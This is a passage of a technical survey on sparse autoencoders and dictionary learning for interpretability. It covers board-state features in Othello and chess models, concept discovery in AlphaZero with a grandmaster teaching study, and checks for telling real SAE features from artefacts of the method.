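| Has a piece pinned to the king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The 0.96 for the queen is weak evidence of success, because an SAE on a random network gets 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or the notation. Castling, for instance, appears in the move list as "0-0". The F1 score also favours common properties. A feature that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *p*, the share of positions with the property, so its score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For a property that holds in 35% of positions, this is 0.52. Being in check is a much better test, because the random network does badly on it and the trained one has a perfect detector.

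Forks and pins are difficult for a different reason. Even the probes, which had labels, scored below 0.7 on them, so the model may not represent these ideas as single directions, or at all. If the features don't exist, failing to find them is not a flaw in the SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude pieces that were still on their starting squares. With those pieces included, an SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 for reconstruction. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so it is possible to guess where they are just from how far along the text is. Excluding them lowered the score to 0.01.

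The board measures were most useful for comparing SAEs. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual label-free measures, but the larger ones represented the board better. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a new sparsity penalty, the sum of *zᵢᵖ* over the features, where *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*. They lowered *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training, which moves the penalty from the L1 norm towards a count of active features. With this penalty, ordinary SAEs matched gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and need 50% more computation per pass.

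Researchers wrote the property lists, so neither measure counts real features that they did not think of. The measures also do not show whether the model uses a feature to choose its next move.

### From the board to the rules

The rules of Othello define which moves are legal but not how a network should keep track of the board from a list of moves, so knowing the board does not reveal the algorithm. Cao and colleagues cite a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games rather than random ones. It predicted legal moves, and researchers could read the board state from it, but it could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal moves, it mostly produced invalid games.

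Cao and colleagues therefore looked for the rules in the version trained on random games. They sorted illegal moves into three types: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps nothing, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The model's moves are mostly legal. Of 1,000 games they sampled from it, 885 contained no illegal moves.

To study violations, they took a game of random legal moves and replaced one move with an illegal one. As a control, they replaced the same move with a different legal one in another copy of the game. A linear probe trained on moves labeled legal or illegal separated the two well, with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

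They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation *z* travels from one move to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares this distance with the usual distance at the same point in legal games, then compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. Illegal moves tend to make the steps unusually short. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.68 on the model's activations. It did better on moves that trap nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60).

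Cao and colleagues then measured the same distance between sparse codes instead of activations, using eight kinds of SAE with 8,192 features each. Karvonen and colleagues had released five of these, and Cao and colleagues added three of their own. Because a denser code might have an advantage, they chose versions with similar numbers of active features, ranging from 184 to 260 around a target of 219. A gated SAE did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75, and several others also beat the raw activations. They ranked the eight on the same 500 games, so the best score may be slightly too high.

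This adds modest evidence that a dictionary can make information about the rules easier to find without labels. It doesn't show that the dictionary contains a feature for any particular rule, because the distance combines changes in all 8,192 features. Cao and colleagues leave for future work whether changing the activations would make the model break a rule.

The comparison also shows how much the choice of dictionary matters, since board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 even at similar sparsity. Some of the difference may come from training, because the three new SAEs were trained on rescaled activations and the older five were not. Even the good dictionaries do not describe the position compactly, since 219 active features is more than three per square.

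### AlphaZero and the limits of human concepts

A list of properties is more likely to be incomplete when the model plays better than the people who write the list. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became much stronger than the best human players. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. The search explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them.

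In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for human concepts in the network. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained probes for components of the evaluation used by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and for 116 concepts of their own. Many probes succeeded. Accuracy typically stayed low until AlphaZero had trained for about 32,000 steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy rose through about the first ten of 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier layers. The later layers might be selecting moves or computing features that were not on the list.

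They therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of dictionary learning. It approximates the activations as weighted sums of patterns, where both the patterns and the weights are non-negative. The method found patterns without labels, and some of them made sense to people. But McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which were of most interest.

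Human concepts also become harder to detect in the later layers of a different kind of chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but low accuracy is weak evidence for that, since a network may discard a concept after using it or store it in a less accessible form.

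### Searching for one concept at a time

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and to teach them to grandmasters. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

Schut and colleagues find each concept by solving a separate sparse problem, rather than by learning a dictionary to reconstruct activations. Sparsity in their method limits how many neurons a concept's direction involves, not how many directions are active at once. Their method also draws on AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play, which an SAE does not use.

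They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The aim was to find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and a clearly worse line from the same search. Let *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ be the activations after *t* moves along the better and the worse line. The concept is then the vector *v* that solves

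minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

The constraint requires the better line to contain at least as much of the concept as the worse one at every step. It also needs a positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. For example, suppose the better line's activations exceed the worse line's by (2, 0.5, −1) after one move and by (1, −0.5, 0.5) after two. With a margin of 1, the solution is *v* = (1, 0, 0). Its dot products with the two differences are 2 and 1, and any vector that met the margin using the other two neurons would have a larger norm.

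The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. Schut and colleagues also added worse lines that branch off from the better one after its first move, its second, and so on. Each added line brings more constraints, which makes *v* less likely to reflect a chance difference between one pair of lines.

Even so, many vectors will satisfy the constraints from a single position, because those constraints come from only a few lines of play and the layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 neurons. They report that many of their vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. Separating useful concepts from the rest therefore depends mostly on the filters.

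They chose where to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They fed 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. At layer 19, the end of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. At a later layer that helps choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The input positions from AlphaZero's games spanned slightly fewer directions than those from the human games, so a greater variety of positions doesn't obviously explain the difference.

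### Teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and require that it can help another player. To test this, they collected more positions, which they call prototypes, in which the same vector *v* separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. AlphaZero was the teacher, and the student was an earlier version that played competently but agreed with the teacher's top move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes by minimising the KL divergence between its move probabilities and the teacher's, then measured how often it chose the teacher's move on the others.

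As a control, they trained the same pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The pupil learned the concept's positions faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The test is a good way to find out whether a group of positions has something learnable in common, and it doesn't require a name for the concept. But the pupil trains only on positions and the teacher's moves, and *v* is used only to choose the positions. The pupil's success therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero relies on *v* when it plays. Pupils trained on prototypes also improved more than the control pupils on random positions, so the prototypes may have been better teaching material in general, not just better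 examples of one idea.

The novelty filter asks whether activations from AlphaZero's games describe a concept better than activations from human games do. Schut and colleagues extracted the main perpendicular directions from each set of activations, rebuilt *v* as well as possible from the first *k* of them, and compared the errors:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions)

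They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every *k* they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

"Novelty" is too strong a word for this result, because the measure compares concepts with positions from grandmasters' games rather than with what grandmasters know. A player can understand a plan but rarely get the chance to use it. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, since the vectors come from positions in its own games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because any complex idea will resemble known ones, and they used a numerical measure to avoid arguing about descriptions.

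### Four grandmasters

In the last test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

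| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

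In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In the line that follows, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six, and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

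The study's main weakness is that it had no control group of players. The artificial pupils had a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied ordinary AlphaZero positions for the same length of time. A player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might learn to expect quiet, unnatural-looking moves and score better on any puzzle of this kind. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but reply that world-class players already look for unobvious ideas routinely, so such a hint should help them less than others. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it. Having players study puzzles for one concept and take the test on another would separate the two explanations.

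Each concept was also tested on too few puzzles to show much about it individually, with only four before and about four after. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents a consistent bias, but a few easier puzzles in the second phase could still change a player's score considerably. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error appears too small. Eight rises, three zeros and two falls, all whole numbers and adding up to 11 puzzles, have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average would still be clearly above zero, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent when they come from only four people. A cruder test that ignores the size of each change gives weaker evidence, since eight or more of the ten nonzero changes would be rises about 5% of the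 time if rises and falls were equally likely.

Agreement with AlphaZero is a reasonable measure because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but it is narrow. It ignores different moves that are nearly as good, and it counts the right move in full even when the player chose it for another reason. The players wrote down their thinking, which helps show why they chose their moves, and they called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural". An independent engine could measure how much each move worsens the position, which would show whether the players were playing better chess or only more like AlphaZero.

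Schut and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary and the result as a small-scale proof of concept, and the evidence supports that description. The evidence that AlphaZero's games contain plans that world champions miss, and can partly learn from examples, is stronger than the evidence that each vector isolates one new concept.

The concepts are also hard to describe. Schut and colleagues describe the one in the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that what its puzzles have in common is not immediately clear. Strong players knew each of these ideas but were surprised by the combination. To narrow down the meaning, Schut and colleagues built a graph linking the new vectors to those for human concepts, based on how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur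 together. The graph shows how a new concept relates to familiar ones, but it doesn't provide a rule that a player could follow.

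## Telling real features from artefacts of the method

In Othello and chess, researchers could check a dictionary's features against the position on the board. Elsewhere, they mostly judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations and how easily people can describe its features, but a dictionary can do well on both measures and still contain the wrong features.

### When a sparse code is unique

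Suppose we know the dictionary *W*, and two different codes *z* and *z*′, each with at most *k* nonzero entries, give the same activation. Then *W*(*z* − *z*′) = 0. The difference between the codes has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, so some combination of 2*k* or fewer columns of *W*, with nonzero weights, sums to zero. If every set of 2*k* columns is linearly independent, no such combination exists, and an activation can have at most one code with *k* or fewer nonzero entries.

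The earlier three-direction example fails this condition for *k* = 2 because the directions add up to zero. The activation (1.5, 0.866), or 2*d*₁ + *d*₂, can therefore also be written as *d*₁ − *d*₃. This second code has an L1 norm of 2, against 3 for the correct one, so the L1 penalty favours it. With the second code, the output appears to come entirely from *d*₃ instead of *d*₂.

This code was excluded because it needed a negative weight, but a slightly different dictionary removes that need. Let *d*₄ = (0.5, 0.866), the opposite of *d*₃. The activation is then *d*₁ + *d*₄, so both weights are positive and their L1 norm is 2. An SAE that had learned *d*₄ instead of *d*₂ would reconstruct this activation perfectly, with a lower penalty than the correct dictionary.

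Exact cancellation is less of a problem in thousands of dimensions. If the directions are in general position, any *d* of them are independent in *d* dimensions, so exact codes with up to *d*/2 active features are unique. But real reconstructions are approximate, and directions that nearly cancel are almost as much of a problem. Theorists therefore require a margin γ > 0 such that ‖*Wv*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖ for every vector *v* with at most 2*k* nonzero entries.

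Finding the right dictionary *W* is a separate problem from finding the right code *z*, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. For any invertible matrix *M*, *Wz* = (*WM*)(*M*⁻¹*z*), so without sparsity the dictionary *WM* fits the data as well as *W* does. Sparsity narrows the choice only if the data contain enough different combinations of features.

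An example adapted from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows how an L1 penalty can favour a dictionary that lacks a real feature. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "tree" and "sidewalk". Half the inputs contain only a tree, and half contain both. With the correct dictionary, the weights for these inputs have L1 norms of 1 and 2, an average of 1.5. A dictionary with entries for "tree" and "tree beside a sidewalk" also reconstructs every input, with norms of 1 and √2, an average of about 1.21. This second dictionary has the lower penalty, even though it has no feature for sidewalks. Adding inputs with only a sidewalk would rule it out, because it could represent them only with a negative weight for "tree".

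A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have the right dictionary and still compute the wrong codes. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an SAE's one-pass encoder must get some codes wrong when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, including cases where a slower method would find the unique answer. This is because the values the encoder computes before its nonlinear step span no more dimensions than the activation.

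### Planted features

Researchers can measure how often SAEs find the wrong dictionary by generating activations from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In one version all features were equally common, and in the other a few were common and most were rare.

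Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a similar test, the Linear Representation Bench. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each absent at least 99% of the time, and the dictionaries tested on it had 16,000 entries. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity to a learned direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was above 0.95.

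| Type of SAE | Korznikov and colleagues, equally common features | Korznikov and colleagues, mostly rare features | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 84.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 84.8% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 83.7% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | not tested | not tested | 0% |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. When all features were equally common, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. When most features were rare, all four types explained about 71% but found almost only the most common features. This bias matters for discovery because the features nobody knew about may be rare.

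The two benchmarks give different results for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, probably because one is much harder. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery improved sharply once the number of dimensions passed roughly 2*k* ln(*N*/*k*), for *k* active features out of *N*. By that rule, the harder benchmark, from Korznikov and colleagues, needed about 200 dimensions but had only 100, while Tang and colleagues' needed about 90 and had 768. Still, TopK's result was near-perfect in the harder test, so the others did not have to fail. Even in the easier test, the ReLU SAE's best matches had an average similarity of only 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for the closest of 16,000 random directions.

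Tang and colleagues also give a small example in which an SAE reaches almost zero reconstruction loss without finding any of four planted features. Its encoder and decoder both have the wrong directions, but the decoder's errors compensate for the encoder's.

Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), never occur together, and an SAE has two entries. The first entry responds with strength 1 to either feature and writes (0.5, 0.5), while the second is dead. Each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.5. A small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce this error, so training can leave the features merged. This helps explain why periodically resetting dead entries improves SAEs.

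One objection to all such tests is that real activations may not look like random mixtures of independent directions. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) respond in *Sparse Transformer* by training a language model with known components on real text, a large set of simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at once, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors, the structure an SAE assumes. The neurons were also fairly easy to describe. Given descriptions of them, a language model could tell which passages activated a neuron 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

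They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer with the correct size and sparsity. For each neuron's output vector, they found the closest learned direction, then averaged the similarities. The SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709, while random directions would score about 0.24. The SAE did better than chance, but most of its directions were far from the true ones. The transcoder did better partly because this layer has exactly the form that a transcoder uses to imitate it. On the Linear Representation Bench, the transcoder recovered only 23.6% of features, far fewer than the best SAEs, so these results don't establish that either method is generally more faithful.

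### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Without knowing the true features, researchers can at least check whether a score falls when there are no learned features to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had Pythia's weights from before training. Others had new random weights, with each matrix matching the mean and variance of its trained counterpart. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between words and activations.

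They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. In many settings the trained and random networks scored similarly, while the control with random token vectors scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures showed much the same pattern.

An SAE can find a feature for the word "watermelon" in an untrained network, probably because text is already sparse. Most words are absent from any given sentence, and if an input is a sparse mixture *Dz*, multiplying it by a random matrix *R* gives *RDz*, a sparse mixture with the same code *z*. The feature is real in the sense that the activations encode the word, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

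Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the average scores missed. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs can find learned features, and claim only that a high average score doesn't show that they have. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models they tested, and earlier tests on a one-layer language model and on chess separated the two clearly. In chess, the properties on the researchers' list depend on many earlier moves, so a random network has less chance of passing them along.

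Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. One version had fixed random decoder directions and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the summary comparison, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

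| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing meant copying feature strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

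These results are less damaging than they first look. A similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, which allows a lot of movement in 2,304 dimensions. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it and stay within the limit. The third version is therefore better described as a partly trained SAE. The completely fixed versions explained only about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on causal editing. But a fixed random decoder matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts with one feature, and both scored 0.70 in one setting. Among tens of thousands of features, one will often correlate with a given concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

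### Different seeds, sizes and sparsity settings

If a dictionary listed a network's true features, training it again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs but did better on planted features, so the more consistent method is evidently not always the more accurate one.

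Changing the dictionary's size also changes the features, since larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue from such comparisons that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, which split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a feature that looks basic in one dictionary may be a combination of features in another.

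Sometimes a concept is split unevenly between features, which researchers call absorption. Tang and colleagues describe a "dog" feature that responds to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds but not to border collies, which have their own feature. Looking only at the examples that activate the "dog" feature would not reveal this gap. Tang and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind arise naturally when concepts form a hierarchy.

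The sparsity setting has a similar effect. In the example of the tree and the sidewalk, an SAE limited to one active feature per input must learn "tree beside a sidewalk" as a unit to reconstruct everything. A limit that is too loose is also a problem, because the SAE can use extra features to correct errors. Heap and colleagues varied the L1 penalty on data with planted features, and SAEs found the true features almost perfectly only when the penalty was in a middle range and the dictionary was large enough. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real network, so that range is also unknown.

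How much this instability matters depends on the claim. A feature that appears with only one seed can still affect the output, and ablation can show that it does. Instability is a much bigger problem for a claim to have found everything a network represents, or for an argument that the network lacks a concept because no feature for it turned up.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues defend the idea that there is a true list of features. They assume that every activation is an exact, sparse sum of *M* atomic features, with at most *K* active at once, and that the features' directions satisfy the margin condition above. They also assume that every combination of *K* features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact dictionary can describe the activations with fewer than *K* features per input. A dictionary with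 fewer than *M* entries would need at least 2*K* features for some inputs.

A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small and only approximate, as real ones usually are. With suitable sparsity and nearly optimal training, a small dictionary recovers the most common atoms in its data, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. Two dictionaries could therefore share the common atoms even if they differ in many other features. The theorem also fits the results with planted features, where SAEs found the common ones and missed the rest.

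Peng and colleagues tested this account on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and the narrower ones. Peng and colleagues found instances of this in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of these hierarchies, recovery was best in one of the two largest SAE sizes.

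The theory passed tests it could have failed, which weakens the claim that SAE features are arbitrary. But the remaining 30% of features did not persist, even in the favourable direction from small to large. Persistence also doesn't show where a feature comes from. If a random network passes on the sparse structure of its input, SAEs trained on it could also learn matching features for common words. The theorems assume that atoms exist, so they don't establish what an SAE finds if a network represents some things in another way.

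### New combinations of features

Another weakness appears when familiar features occur together for the first time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. With three features, for instance, the training data might contain the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A method could then learn to detect the first feature partly through signs of the second, which would work well until the first appeared with the third.

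One study compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each activation. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, predictions from its codes were about 97% accurate on new combinations of features, even with 10,000 features. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over a simple probe on the raw activations. The SAEs' weak performance came mainly from their dictionaries, since keeping an SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA hardly improved recovery.

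Learning the dictionary with FISTA instead of an SAE gave 92% accuracy on new combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the probe. In a test with 100 features, FISTA recovered them almost perfectly from about 1,000 training examples, while SAEs still did worse even with more data. With 5,000 features, FISTA failed too.

There is less evidence from real networks. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the FISTA dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, a TopK SAE 94.6% and a probe on raw activations 95.6%. These tasks don't withhold particular combinations, so they don't test whether SAEs fail on new ones. The risk is still worth taking seriously in science, where a dataset may contain certain cell types from only one laboratory, or certain symptoms only in older patients.

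### Knockoffs and sensitivity tests

Some remedies use extra information to pick out trustworthy features. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that ties a few dictionary entries to directions researchers already know. On their benchmark, it raised the share of other features found from 84.9% to 87.6% for a TopK SAE and from 84.8% to 89.4% for a BatchTopK SAE. These gains are modest, and the method helps least when researchers know few directions in advance.

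Knockoffs deal with a different problem, which is that some of thousands of features will correlate with any label by chance. For each feature, researchers create a fake version, the knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. They then fit a classifier to the real and fake features together and compare their coefficients:

*W*ⱼ = |β of feature *j*| − |β of its knockoff|

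A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, researchers choose the lowest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number with *W*ⱼ ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to Pythia-70M with 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features. With *q* set to 0.1, the method kept 129 of the 512, of which no more than about 13 should be false discoveries on average.

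The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation, which is a poor fit for features that are never negative and often exactly zero, and he reports only one random seed. The word "real" is also misleading, because the method tests whether a feature is associated with sentiment. A feature for commas may be genuine and still fail because it has nothing to do with sentiment, so the 383 rejected features are not necessarily noise. A feature for the word "terrible" could pass even in an untrained network. Knockoffs are best suited to studies where researchers have a label, such as a diagnosis, and want to know which of many features are associated with it.

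Sensitivity tests look for inputs that should activate a feature but don't, like the missing border collies. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages that activated each feature and had a language model write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Because the language model works from examples instead of a description of the feature, a bad description can't distort the result.

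In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, the study found 1,347 that had high interpretability scores and met its other conditions. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, close to the 83% for passages that succeeded. The failures therefore came mostly from the features rather than from poor imitations.

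By the same numbers, about 94% of the readable features passed the halfway mark. The share is probably lower for the dictionary as a whole, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that need a long context. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, whereas Peng and colleagues found that broad features returned in their largest SAEs. Both findings can be true, because a large dictionary may contain one good feature for "dog" along with many narrow ones that respond unreliably.

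### Checks that need no answer key

Researchers can run four checks on any network, whether or not they have a reference algorithm.

1. **Train the same SAE on an untrained copy.** The random weights should match the size of the trained ones, layer by layer. Comparing average scores isn't enough, so researchers should look for the particular feature they care about. If the untrained copy has it too, the feature may simply reflect the input. The trained network may still use it, but it can't count as something the network learned to compute.

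2. **Repeat the training with several seeds**, and if possible with other dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. Researchers can then match features by the similarity of their directions and by whether they activate on the same inputs. If *m* directions are spread evenly over *d* dimensions, the best match by chance has a similarity of about √(2 ln *m* / *d*). For 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions this is below 0.08, so a match of 0.7 is not luck. In a small network, chance matches are much closer. Features that don't recur need stronger evidence from elsewhere.

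3. **Test features on held-out data.** This means fixing a feature's description and its threshold first, then checking both on new examples, including ones that should activate the feature and might not. The new data should differ in ways that matter, such as coming from another laboratory or containing unfamiliar combinations. A random split of one dataset would repeat whatever accidental patterns the dataset has.

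4. **Ablate the feature and compare the effect with a control.** The control can be a random direction or an unrelated feature of the same strength. Since SAEs with partly random directions can do well at causal editing, a change in the output is not enough by itself. The chosen feature should change the output more than the control does, in the direction its description predicts, and on ordinary inputs as well as on those that activate it most.

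## A neural solver for the travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 100 cities there are 99!/2 possible tours, or about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵. Exact solvers avoid trying them all. Concorde, the best known, can find the shortest tour on maps of up to tens of thousands of cities and prove that it is the shortest, although its running time can grow exponentially with the number of cities.

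People have also written faster rules that usually give good tours. The nearest-neighbour rule always goes to the closest unvisited city. 2-opt starts from a complete tour and keeps replacing two of its links with two others whenever that makes the tour shorter. A trained network might follow a rule like these, but nobody has shown that any network does. A network that builds its tour one city at a time and never revises it is unlikely to use 2-opt.

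### The solver and its dictionary

Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, trained a dictionary on a solver of this kind. The solver uses the Attention Model (AM), a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the coordinates of all the cities and produces one activation for each city. The decoder then builds the tour. At each step, it scores every remaining city using a summary of the whole map and the current city's activation, and the solver moves to the city with the highest score.

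Narad and colleagues trained the solver by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need examples of correct tours. The solver generated tours for maps of 100 cities placed at random in a square, and training adjusted its weights to favour shorter tours. They report that its tours were about 99% optimal compared with Concorde's. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, measured a larger gap for their own copy of the AM, whose tours on such maps were 4.35% longer than the best ones. Findings about one copy may therefore not hold for the other.

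The dictionary was a TopK SAE trained on the encoder's last-layer activations from 100,000 maps. Narad and colleagues tried 24 combinations of three settings: the number of features (1, 4 or 16 times the number of activation dimensions), the share of features that could be active for each city (1% or 10%), and the coefficient of an added L1 penalty (from 0.0001 to 0.1). They chose 4 times as many features as dimensions, 10% active and an L1 coefficient of 0.001. With these settings, the SAE reconstructed the activations almost perfectly.

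The encoder runs once for each map, before the tour begins, so its features can describe the layout of the cities but not which ones the solver has already visited. Even a complete list of these features would leave out the decoder's part of the procedure.

### Ten maps in one picture

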